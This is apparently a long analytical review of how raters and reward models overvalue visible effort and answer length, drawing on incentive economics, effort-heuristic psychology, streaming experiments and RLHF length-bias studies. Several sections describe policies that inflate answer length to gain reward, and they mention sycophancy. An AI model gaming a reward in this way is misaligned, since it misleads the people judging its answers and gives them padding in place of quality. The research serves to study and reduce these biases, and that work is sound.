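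The remaining axiom concerns systems that use tools. Each pair of tools can add another dimension of quality, such as whether one tool's output is passed correctly to the next, so ten tools could mean 55 dimensions. Wang and Huang use this axiom to show that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

Their main result also needs an assumption about what the system maximises. Let wᵢ be the value of dimension i to the designer, rᵢ its weight in the reward, and gᵢ(eᵢ) the quality that effort eᵢ produces. The system behaves as if it were maximising the sum of w̃ᵢgᵢ(eᵢ) within its budget, where

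$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to goals the system has come to share with the designer. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into every dimension the evaluation leaves out, and that the designer gets less value than the same budget could have produced. They call the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ the distortion index, Dᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for any dimension outside the evaluation, which is lower than for any dimension inside it.

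The proof is short because most of the conclusion is already built into the weights. The formula multiplies the value of every unscored dimension by 1 − λ and the value of every scored one by something larger. Any system that allocates a fixed budget according to those weights will underinvest in the unscored dimensions. The step from "evaluation is incomplete" to these particular weights needs defending, because it does not follow from the axioms.

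Wang and Huang's axiom does not make distortion a mathematical necessity, although they present it as one. Suppose an answer has two qualities, worth 1 and 2 per unit to the designer, and the reward is the first quality plus twice the second. This satisfies the axiom because evaluation has reduced two dimensions to one. Wang and Huang explicitly count a single score as one dimension, and they place no restriction on how the reduction works. Yet a system that maximises this score does exactly what the designer wants. Distortion comes from a score that weights qualities wrongly, and the number of dimensions in the score does not determine whether the weights are right. No real reward model has exactly the right weights, so some distortion is very likely in practice.

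The distortion index also has a flaw, because a dimension's index is informative only when compared with the indices of the other dimensions. Suppose a designer values accuracy, coverage and tone at 1 each, the reward gives them weights of 3, 7 and 0, and λ is one half. The effective weights, and so the indices, are 2, 4 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system gives about 20% of its effort to accuracy, 79% to coverage and 1% to tone, while the designer would want a third for each. According to one of Wang and Huang's corollaries, a dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort. Accuracy has an index of 2 but gets too little, because the budget is fixed and coverage takes most of it.

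Length gaming is one of the paper's two worked illustrations. The paper argues that if scores rise with length while the designer values conciseness, length has an index above 1, so the system overinvests in it and produces needlessly long answers. But the model requires every dimension to have a positive value to the designer. Padding has zero value, so its index is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. If the designer prefers short answers, length has a negative value, which the model also excludes.

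One could fix the example by treating length as coverage, which has some value. The model would then explain why a system asked for the causes of a war adds a ninth and tenth instead of checking the first eight, but not why it repeats the first eight in a closing summary.

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They cite earlier findings of sycophancy, meaning answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy, and describe the link between scores and length as well documented. Both fit their theoretical model, but researchers knew of both before Wang and Huang built it. The paper suggests controlled tests for future work, such as giving the same AI model more tools and checking whether unscored qualities get worse.

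They have a good point about measurement. Before training a policy on a reward model's score, developers can compute how that score responds to a change in an answer, whereas nobody can calculate how much one more billed hour raises a partner's opinion of an associate. The designer's own values are harder to measure. Wang and Huang would estimate those values from experts or user studies, but people who overrate long answers in comparisons may also overrate them when giving these estimates.

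### Competing for rank

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills are much the same as the day before. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) explains such jumps as prizes. The chance of earning the president's salary makes everyone who might become president work harder in more junior jobs, regardless of how productive the president is.

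In their model two workers, j and k, compete. Each produces μ + ε, where μ is the part the worker chooses, at a cost of C(μ), and ε is luck. Lazear and Rosen think of μ as skill acquired early in a career, but it can equally be effort. The worker with the higher output gets W₁ and the other gets W₂, whatever the margin. Worker j wins with probability G(μⱼ − μₖ), where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference in their luck. A little more μ raises that probability at a rate of g(μⱼ − μₖ), the density of the same distribution. Two workers with the same costs choose the same μ, so the difference is zero and the condition for each becomes

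$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

Each then wins half the time, just as they would if neither had tried. But neither can safely try less, because the other would then win more often.

This effort is not necessarily wasted. Let a unit of output be worth 1, let μ cost μ²/2, and suppose that when both workers have an even chance of winning, raising μ increases a worker's chance at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit. With a gap of 4 between the prizes, each worker chooses a μ of 1, the efficient amount, and keeps 0.5 on average after the cost of effort. With a gap of 8, each chooses 2, produces 2 and bears a cost of 2, which leaves nothing. A rival firm with a smaller gap could hire both away. Lazear and Rosen show that this competition leads to the same effort as paying workers directly for output, provided the workers do not mind risk. Where luck matters more, effort changes the odds less,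 so the gap has to be wider to draw the same effort.

Firms may still prefer contests because it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how well each person did. A comparison also removes errors that affect both contestants, such as a supervisor's harsh marking. Both advantages also apply when a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of marking each one. But contestants put their effort into whatever decides the ranking. If a law firm promotes whichever of two identical associates bills more hours, both will stay late, each will still have an even chance of promotion, and the partners will learn nothing about either from the hours.

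In a contest between unequal workers, firms can give the weaker one a head start if everyone knows who is stronger. In Lazear and Rosen's model, competition between firms sets this head start at about half the difference between the two workers' efficient outputs, so the stronger worker keeps an advantage. If only the workers know who is stronger, the weaker ones prefer to enter contests meant for the stronger, where the prizes are better. A firm can keep them out by widening the gap between its prizes until only the stronger find it worth entering, but the stronger then work more than is efficient. Lazear and Rosen compare this outcome to Akerlof's rat race, though contests also draw effort from workers who have no hidden ability to reveal.

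### Telling the mechanisms apart

Counts of hours or words cannot distinguish these mechanisms, because they may rise in all of them. The table lists what else to look for. An evaluator is "fooled" if its estimates of quality are wrong on average. In a rat race and in signal jamming, employers are not fooled, because they have learned from experience what the signal is worth. A teacher who gave higher marks for longer essays and never discounted for padding would be fooled, and so would fit neither model, although the students would still pad their essays.

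| Mechanism | Is the evaluator fooled? | Do better senders send more? | Does the extra effort produce anything? | What happens if the evaluator stops looking at the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat race | No. Hours correctly separate the types. | Yes, because it costs them less. | Yes, but less than it costs. | Hours fall to the efficient level, and the evaluator can no longer tell the types apart without some other sign. |
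| Signal jamming | No. The evaluator subtracts the effort it expects. | No. All make the same effort, though ability also raises the measure. | It does in Holmström's model. Padding in an essay produces nothing. | The effort stops, and the evaluator loses what the measure revealed about ability. |
| Multitask distortion | Possibly. The measure can misstate overall value, and an employer may know this and have nothing better. | Not in general. Effort follows the reward and the cost of earning it. | Yes on the measured task, at the expense of the others. | Effort returns to the neglected tasks if the worker has some other reason to do them. |
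| Contest | No, if rank follows output, although luck may pick the winner. | Equal contestants send the same amount. Those with lower costs usually send more. | Yes, if output decides the ranking. | Effort moves to whatever decides the ranking instead. |

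## Do judges reward effort they can see?

Employers in a rat race know from experience what long hours are worth, but real evaluators may not be so well informed. Psychologists have tested this by having people rate the same piece of work while varying how much effort they believe went into it. Any difference in the ratings must then come from that belief.

People can learn about effort from a statement, such as a gallery label giving the hours a painting took, or from watching the work happen or an animation that looks like work. Length also suggests effort in writing, but unlike changing a painting's label, lengthening an answer changes the thing being judged.

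### Stated effort

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004), in *The effort heuristic*, ran three experiments on how stated effort affects judgements of quality. In one, people rated a poem after being told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more, thought it was better and expected a poetry magazine to pay more for it.

Another experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants were told that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Participants who called themselves art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

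In the last experiment, people saw pictures of medieval arms and armour. The piece of interest had supposedly taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours, and the picture of it was either sharp or blurred. More hours again brought higher ratings, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred.

*Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from this research that people probably overvalue difficult works of high culture and undervalue accessible ones. The result for blurred armour does not quite support that conclusion, because a judge who cannot see an object clearly has good reason to use other evidence.

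Suppose a judge knows that armour that took 110 hours deserves 7 out of 10 on average, and armour that took 15 hours deserves 5. The judge looks at one piece and forms an impression, s, that is only partly reliable. The best estimate of its quality has the same form as the employers' estimate in Holmström's model:

$$\text{rating} = (1-k)\,m + k\,s$$

Here m is the average rating for armour that took that many hours, and k is the reliability of the impression. For the same impression, the stated hours change the rating by (1 − k) × (7 − 5). That is 0.4 points if a sharp picture gives a k of 0.8, and 1.2 points if a blurred one gives a k of 0.4. This judge makes no mistake in rating the same piece higher when it supposedly took longer, or in relying on the hours more when the picture is blurred. To show that people overvalue effort, we would have to know how much better 110-hour armour really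 is.

These well-known findings have also replicated only in part. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues to repeat the first two experiments. They replicated the result for the paintings but not the one for the poem, and a revised attempt with participants from a different website gave mixed results.

In *The input bias*, Chinander and Schweitzer (2003) provide better evidence of a mistake, because they also asked people whether the effort should count. They recorded two student talks, one on electronic ink and one on optical switches, and showed both to 83 people. An information sheet gave one speaker's preparation time as 8 hours and 34 minutes and the other's as 37 minutes. Half the viewers saw the times swapped.

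On a ten-point scale, viewers gave the talk on electronic ink an average of 7.11 when the stated preparation time was long and 5.86 when it was short. The talk on optical switches averaged 7.38 and 6.62. About three-quarters of the viewers said that preparation time should not influence their ratings, but these viewers' ratings of the electronic ink talk still differed by almost 1.5 points depending on the stated time. Their ratings of the optical switches talk differed by 0.6, which could have been chance.

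A student audience cannot judge some aspects of a talk, such as whether the speaker has understood the technology, so preparation time might still have been useful evidence. The cost of a machine is less likely to be useful evidence about fudge, which people can judge by tasting it. Chinander and Schweitzer asked 60 people outside a college dormitory to taste two kinds and say which was better, on a scale from 1 (fudge A is much better) to 7 (fudge B is much better). The average was 3.43 when A supposedly came from the expensive machine and 5.00 when B did. Fifty of the 60 thought the cost of the machinery should not matter, but their averages were almost the same as everyone else's, so something they considered irrelevant had changed their ratings. Most also believed that it had not influenced them.

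One possible explanation is that people notice more strengths in a talk they expect to be good. To test this, Chinander and Schweitzer showed 63 students the electronic ink talk and told them the preparation time only afterwards. Ratings averaged 7.65 when the stated time was long and 6.21 when it was short. The stated time could not have affected how the students watched the talk, although a long one may have made them remember it more favourably.

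The bias disappeared when the product was very bad. In a taste test of iced teas with 160 people, the supposed cost of the machinery affected preferences between two sweetened teas much as it had with the fudge. When the researchers added salt and lime juice instead of sugar, the cost had no detectable effect. Chinander and Schweitzer suggest that an unpleasant experience makes people judge more carefully. This may not help people who rate chatbot answers much, because a wrong answer to a hard question is harder to notice than a bad taste.

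Chinander and Schweitzer also expect that asking people to justify their judgements could make the bias worse, because hours are a fact they can point to. They did not test this, but it resembles partners in a law firm falling back on billed hours when they cannot agree about the quality of an associate's work. Inputs are also easy to fake. Knowledge at Wharton's *The input bias*, an article about the research, gives the example of George, an employee who pretends to work long hours in the hope of a better review and a bigger raise.

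### The theory in the judge's head

People do not always take effort as a sign of quality. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from long hours. In a second experiment, the researchers mentioned neither idea and varied only whether participants judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first. The question order alone brought different ideas to mind and produced the same result.

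Both ideas are reasonable. If a pianist needs three weeks to learn a piece, a listener may admire the dedication or suspect a lack of ability. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an "effort-derogation effect" for everyday creative work, which they studied using twenty drawings from a creativity test. Most earlier studies asked people to judge the work of professionals, whose effort may seem more likely to have paid off.

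The same uncertainty applies to machines. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites research by Efendić and colleagues, who found that people judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate. People thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they gave it no credit for the extra time. Someone who has used reasoning models might find a chatbot that takes twenty seconds to answer thoughtful, while other people might think it is broken.

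### Work on display

Some businesses make customers wait unnecessarily. Chinander and Schweitzer mention a Japanese manufacturer that delivered custom bicycles three weeks after an order, although each took less than three hours to make. They conjecture that the delay made the bicycles seem more valuable. But a wait may not have this effect if customers cannot see what is happening in the meantime.

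In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested this with simulated travel and dating websites. Some users saw the work in progress while they waited, such as a list of the airlines the travel site was searching. Others received identical results at once. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the experiments, users valued the service more when they had watched the search. The number of sites the service actually searched did not affect how much they valued it.

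The display therefore mattered more than the work or the wait. Buell and Norton varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, and users valued the service more with the display at every length of wait, though their valuations tended to fall as the wait grew. People can prefer a website that makes them wait to one that answers immediately, if it shows them something while they wait.

Chatbots have a display of this kind built in. Most of them stream their answers, showing words on the screen as the model produces them. The pause before the first word may be long if the model reasons first.

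Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, varied only that pause. They recruited 240 Americans who regularly used AI assistants and gave each of them three tasks to do with GPT-4o. Some participants had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advisory ones, such as improving a reply to a friend considering a career change. The software waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer, depending on the participant's group, and then released the words at the same speed for everyone.

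Afterwards, participants rated the answers on seven-point scales. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 with a 2-second pause, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. Average usefulness was 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9 seconds, and the ratings at 20 seconds did not differ detectably from either. The pause had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding, trust or how well the answers met expectations. People also sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text regardless of the pause.

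These differences are small, and Tan and colleagues looked for them on seven scales. If the scales were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one passing the usual significance test would still be about 30%. The thoughtfulness result is strong enough to be fairly convincing despite this, but the usefulness result is not. Thoughtfulness is also the rating one would most expect a pause to affect.

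The participants' explanations are consistent with this. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and 14% worried about a technical fault. Outside the laboratory, a delay often does mean that the AI is thinking, because reasoning models spend extra time on computation. In the experiment, that inference was wrong because the software was holding back an answer that GPT-4o had already begun to write.

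### The same words, streamed or shown at once

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in real votes. They studied compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to replay an old answer or have the model write a new one.

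The developers meant stored answers to appear gradually, like new ones, but a software fault cut the pauses short. The median stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while the median new answer to the same set of questions took 4.3 seconds. The fault created an accidental experiment in which some answers streamed and others appeared almost at once.

In votes that picked a winner, showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points compared with streaming a new answer to the same question. Because the stored answers were copies of earlier streamed ones, Chen and colleagues could also compare results for the same text shown both ways. Across the 265 texts with such votes in both forms, the average text won 57% of the time when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once.

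The comparison of identical texts was not randomized, because different visitors saw the two versions at different times. But it gives almost the same penalty as the randomized comparison, in which the wording could differ slightly. Together, the two results make it hard to attribute the penalty to differences in either visitors or wording.

Visitors could also tick a label to explain their vote. When the same text appeared instantly, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, even though its content had not changed. The labels were optional, and people who had already decided against an answer may have ticked whatever seemed to justify it.

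The effect is easy to exaggerate because most visitors did not vote. Across all conversations in the draw, including those without a vote, replaying an answer reduced how often it won from about 11% to a little under 10%. The questions were also unusual, because the site could replay an answer only if someone had asked the question before. Many were therefore short and simple, such as the capital of France, and the ten most common questions accounted for 62% of the answers. People might judge answers to long, original requests differently.

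Chen and colleagues then tested whether streaming an answer more slowly helps it win votes. Slow answers tend to be long, and slow models are often good ones, so they measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for its model and length. They also compared the model provider's busy and quiet days, because visitors had no control over how busy it was. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers had no detectable advantage in the vote. The comparison of busy and quiet days rules out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. Slower answers did make visitors a little less likely to ask a second question.

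The French result does not contradict the experiment by Tan and colleagues. They lengthened the pause before the first word and kept the speed of the words fixed, while a busy provider could slow the answer at any point. The French result also agrees with Buell and Norton's finding that a longer wait added nothing once people could see the work.

Visitors may have rewarded streaming because it looked like effort. An answer that fills the screen at once may look as if it came from a file, which in this case it had. But replaying the answer as a stream also changed how people read it. Someone who watches an answer arrive is likely to read it from the beginning, at about the speed it appears, while someone given a finished block of text may skim it, miss a point and sincerely conclude that the answer was incomplete.

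Both explanations predict that the replayed answer will lose. They also make the same prediction about slow streaming, because a slower stream shows the same text, and therefore the same apparent work, and a pace below reading speed makes the text no easier to follow. The labels don't distinguish between the explanations either, because visitors might call the answer superficial if they thought little work had gone into it or if they had only skimmed it.

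Chen and colleagues found a penalty of 48 points for answers over 1,500 characters and 19 points for those under 300. The difference could arise because people are more likely to skim a long text, as the reading explanation holds, or because a long text displays more work as it streams. The estimates are imprecise, though, and a more direct test of whether the penalty grows with length showed no clear effect.

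They propose an experiment that could show whether readers give streamed answers more credit because they infer effort or because streaming is easier to read. Every reader would see the same answer, either streamed at a readable pace or shown mostly in one burst at the end. Half of them would be told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If these readers gave streaming less credit than the others did, but found it just as comfortable to read, the extra credit must have come from an inference about effort. If they gave it as much credit as the others did, easier reading would be the better explanation.

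Until someone runs the experiment, the French votes are good evidence that people misjudge fixed text but weak evidence that they reward visible effort. If readers infer effort from streaming, an honest notice about the software might correct their votes, but if they skim, the notice wouldn't help and raters would need more time or a better way to read. In either case, developers who train reward models on such votes would be using preferences that partly reflect how the text appeared on the screen.

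### Length

Chinander and Schweitzer recommend that managers judge important work without knowing what went into it. A school could easily have talks rated without telling the raters how long the speakers had prepared. This doesn't work for length, because anyone who reads an answer also sees how long it is.

Voters on compar:IA clearly preferred longer answers. When two new answers to the same question competed, doubling the length of one was associated with a rise of almost 10 percentage points in its chance of winning. Showing an answer at once therefore lowered its chance of winning about as much as cutting it to a sixth of its length. This comparison is rough because the questions that led to replays were simpler than most.

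The figure for length is weaker evidence than the one for replays because answer length was not assigned at random. Chen and colleagues controlled for which models were competing, so the preference for longer answers is not simply a preference for good models that happen to write more. But they did not hold the content fixed, and the longer of two answers to the same question often contains something the shorter one leaves out.

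*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal et al., 2023) found no preference for longer answers. The same raters could produce both this result and the earlier one. Suppose raters like useful information and mildly dislike padding, so they choose the longer answer 80% of the time when the extra words add something useful and 40% of the time when they are padding. The table shows how often these raters would choose the longer answer in two collections of answers.

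| Share of pairs in which the extra words are useful | Longer answer wins when they are useful | Longer answer wins when they are padding | Longer answer wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 48% |

A researcher would find a strong preference for length in the first collection and almost none in the second, and could not tell from either figure that the raters were judging padding correctly. Conversely, raters who were easily impressed by padding might show no overall preference for length if the long answers also contained more errors.

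*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that AI judges, the language models that grade answers in place of people, prefer longer answers partly because they contain more information. To show how much of the preference is a mistake, a test has to lengthen answers without adding information.

Such a test is easier to run on AI judges than on people. People who have read the short version will remember it when they read the long one, so researchers need a separate group of raters for each version. A language model can grade each version without any memory of the other.

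The results for AI judges are now mixed. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, an older reward model gave correct answers higher scores when they were longer, while several newer models gave them lower scores. The newer models' developers seem to have overcorrected for verbosity.

The newer models were mistaken to choose a wrong answer over a lengthened correct one, because a pupil is better served by a correct solution that goes on too long. Preferring the less wordy answer to a school mathematics problem would have been reasonable if both answers had been correct. The older and newer models therefore made opposite mistakes about length, and it would be wrong to say without qualification that AI judges in 2026 prefer long answers.

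Human raters may be harder to correct than reward models. A developer who finds that one favours padding can change the data and retrain the model. The people who tasted the fudge already believed the machinery was irrelevant, but it biased their judgments anyway. Chinander and Schweitzer doubt that telling people about the bias, or even paying them to avoid it, would do much good.

The evidence that people overvalue a cue is strongest for stated preparation time, the cost of machinery and the way text appears on a screen. Each changed how people judged something they had just watched, tasted or read, though none was part of the thing they were judging. A short pause before an answer probably has a similar but much smaller effect. Stated hours may still be useful evidence when the work itself is hard to judge, as with the blurred armour. Length may be useful evidence too, and longer answers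 often contain more, so anyone who adjusts an arena's rankings for length has to decide how much of that 10-point advantage the longer answers deserved.

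## How a preference for length passes from raters to the trained model

Even a slight preference for longer answers among raters can pass into a reward model's scores and then into the policy, and it can grow at both steps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same chain for biases that come from raters' state when they choose, and notes that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems. For length, researchers have measured each step in experiments. Singhal and colleagues made the fullest early set of measurements in 2023, using models that are now several generations old.

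### From uneven data to uneven scores

They used three preference datasets. WebGPT has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies written by a language model that was told to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other.

The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time in the WebGPT dataset, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These imbalances are modest, but the scores from reward models trained on the data tracked length closely. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each question and found that the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

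A 55.7% imbalance can produce a correlation of 0.72 because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, not how many points an extra sentence adds. Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. It will score longer answers just 0.23 higher, but length will explain all of the variation in its scores.

The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Its confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to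 have been an easy pattern to find in data that was otherwise hard to learn from.

The share of pairs that longer answers win is only a rough guide to how much the reward model's scores favor them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how a bias among raters becomes a gap in reward. They study answers that agree with a user's mistake, but the mathematics applies to any property an answer either has or lacks. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average reward gap between two groups of answers equals the average log-odds of one group beating the other.

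Rare but decisive losses can outweigh many narrow wins in the average reward. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it rambles and makes an obvious error, so it wins only 1% of the time. Longer answers win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours shorter answers on average.

### From scores to longer answers

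Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to train a policy on each reward model, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned to imitate good answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the policy's answer was a single sentence saying that adults have developed the muscle memory to keep still. After PPO, the answer added discomfort, safety concerns, personal preference and medical conditions, and ended by saying that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But some of the longer answers were better. Another question was which mixture a magnet would separate. The policy chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and its answer included a long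 explanation of why the other options were wrong.

To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in ranges of 20 tokens. If answers of 100 to 120 tokens score 0.1 higher after training than before, a change in length cannot explain that gain. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the part of the improvement that did not come from length. It was 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

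The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because after training few answers were still short enough to compare with the earlier ones. The figure was 15% with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the answers shorter. The high figure for Stack may be due partly to the length limit, because the answers were already close to it before training. If longer answers score higher because they add useful content, the method still counts that as a gain from length.

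The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

On WebGPT the target L was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length scored 1 and answers of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. A panel of language models then compared each policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the starting policy. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the learned reward won 58% of these comparisons and the one trained on the formula won 56%. The figures were 63% and 64% on RLCD and 58% and 59% on Stack, and all three differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

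The WebGPT lengths suggest that the judges were not simply counting words. The policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the one trained on the learned reward. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Training on the formula without a KL penalty gave an average of 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%.

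Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting policy would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things more fully. If so, training on length can improve answers in ways unrelated to a judge's preference for length. The result still reflects poorly on the learned reward, which was trained on nearly 20,000 comparisons, because the judges could hardly tell its policy from one trained on a one-line formula.

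Two further checks suggest that answers grew longer because of what the reward models favoured. Earlier researchers had noticed the growth but largely dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. DPO, which does not use PPO, also lengthened answers in all three settings, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. When the researchers ran PPO with a reward model trained to score harmlessness, the answers did not get longer. That model's scores tended to fall with length, since a short refusal is often the safest answer.

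### Attempts to break the link

The same researchers tried to stop the lengthening by changing PPO, the reward or the preference data. The table gives each policy's average length in tokens and how often it beat the standard PPO policy, again according to the panel of language models. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
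| No PPO (starting policy) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| KL penalty three times as large | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled by their recent mean and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers left out of the updates | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Penalty on length | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Preference data balanced by length | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
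| Extra pairs with answers to the wrong question | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Reward model trained only on low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO or the reward brought length back to where it started, but some removed much of the growth with little apparent loss in quality. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time.

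The penalty added (1 − length/N)σ to the reward, where N was the starting policy's average length and σ was the recent spread of the rewards. It worked only on RLCD, and several variants, such as a fixed penalty past a threshold, failed in the same way. The failure on WebGPT makes sense, because if 98% of the available gain comes from length, a penalty that cancels that gain leaves the policy almost nothing to improve. But the penalty also failed on Stack, where about half the gain came from other features, so the lack of other gains cannot fully explain the failures.

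Changing the data had more varied effects. The researchers balanced it by removing pairs until, for every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. The policy then wrote shorter answers than it had at the start of training and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, perhaps because the reward model had learned other features of helpful replies that correlate with length.

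Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question was the only change that weakened the correlation without making the reward model less accurate. These pairs presumably gave the model something easy to learn besides length. But adding them didn't reliably shorten the policy's answers. On RLCD, the answers were longer than under standard PPO.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to confine the preference for length to a second reward model. They trained it alongside the main one on Anthropic's comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The second had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise in its input, all of which made it more likely to learn crude patterns such as length. The two models jointly predicted each choice, so the main model could improve the prediction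 less by learning what the small one already captured. After training, the researchers discarded the small model and used the main one for PPO.

For a policy based on the Alpaca model, ordinary PPO raised the average answer length from 513 to 689, while PPO with the main model raised it to 586. PPO with the small model alone gave 684, which suggests that the small model had captured the preference for length. Human judges favoured the new method over ordinary PPO by about 57% to 43%, counting ties as half, but they saw only a limited number of answers.

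The results for other policies are harder to explain. Ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34% for Alpaca, 7% for LLaMA and 2% for BLOOMZ, yet the correlation between length and reward was weakest for Alpaca (0.18) and strongest for BLOOMZ (0.39). One possible reason is that a correlation over a whole dataset mixes answers to different prompts. Some prompts may have both longer answers and higher scores, but PPO can change only the answers, not the prompts.

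Shen and colleagues also trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries averaged 51 in length with a KL penalty and 220 without one. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. The reward was presumably just as biased toward length in both runs, so the difference came from how far the policy could optimise for it.

### Newer reward models

The problem persists in better language models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models based on Qwen2.5 and Gemma2, using part of the same Anthropic data. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The Qwen2.5 model predicted their choice correctly 81% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. The figures for Gemma2 were 81% and 48%, so it did slightly worse than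 chance when people had chosen the shorter answer.

These figures imply that the Qwen2.5 reward model scored the longer answer higher about 65% of the time and the Gemma2 model about 69%, compared with 58% for the people whose choices they were predicting. A reward model will exaggerate a tendency in this way whenever it has little other information to predict from. If length were its only input, its most accurate prediction would be the longer answer every time.

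Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve relating reward to length. Reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. If all reward models behaved like this, policies would stop gaining reward from extra length beyond about 100 tokens.

Answers from more recent policies have grown far beyond that point. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode off, on prompts from a chatbot arena. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open model. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

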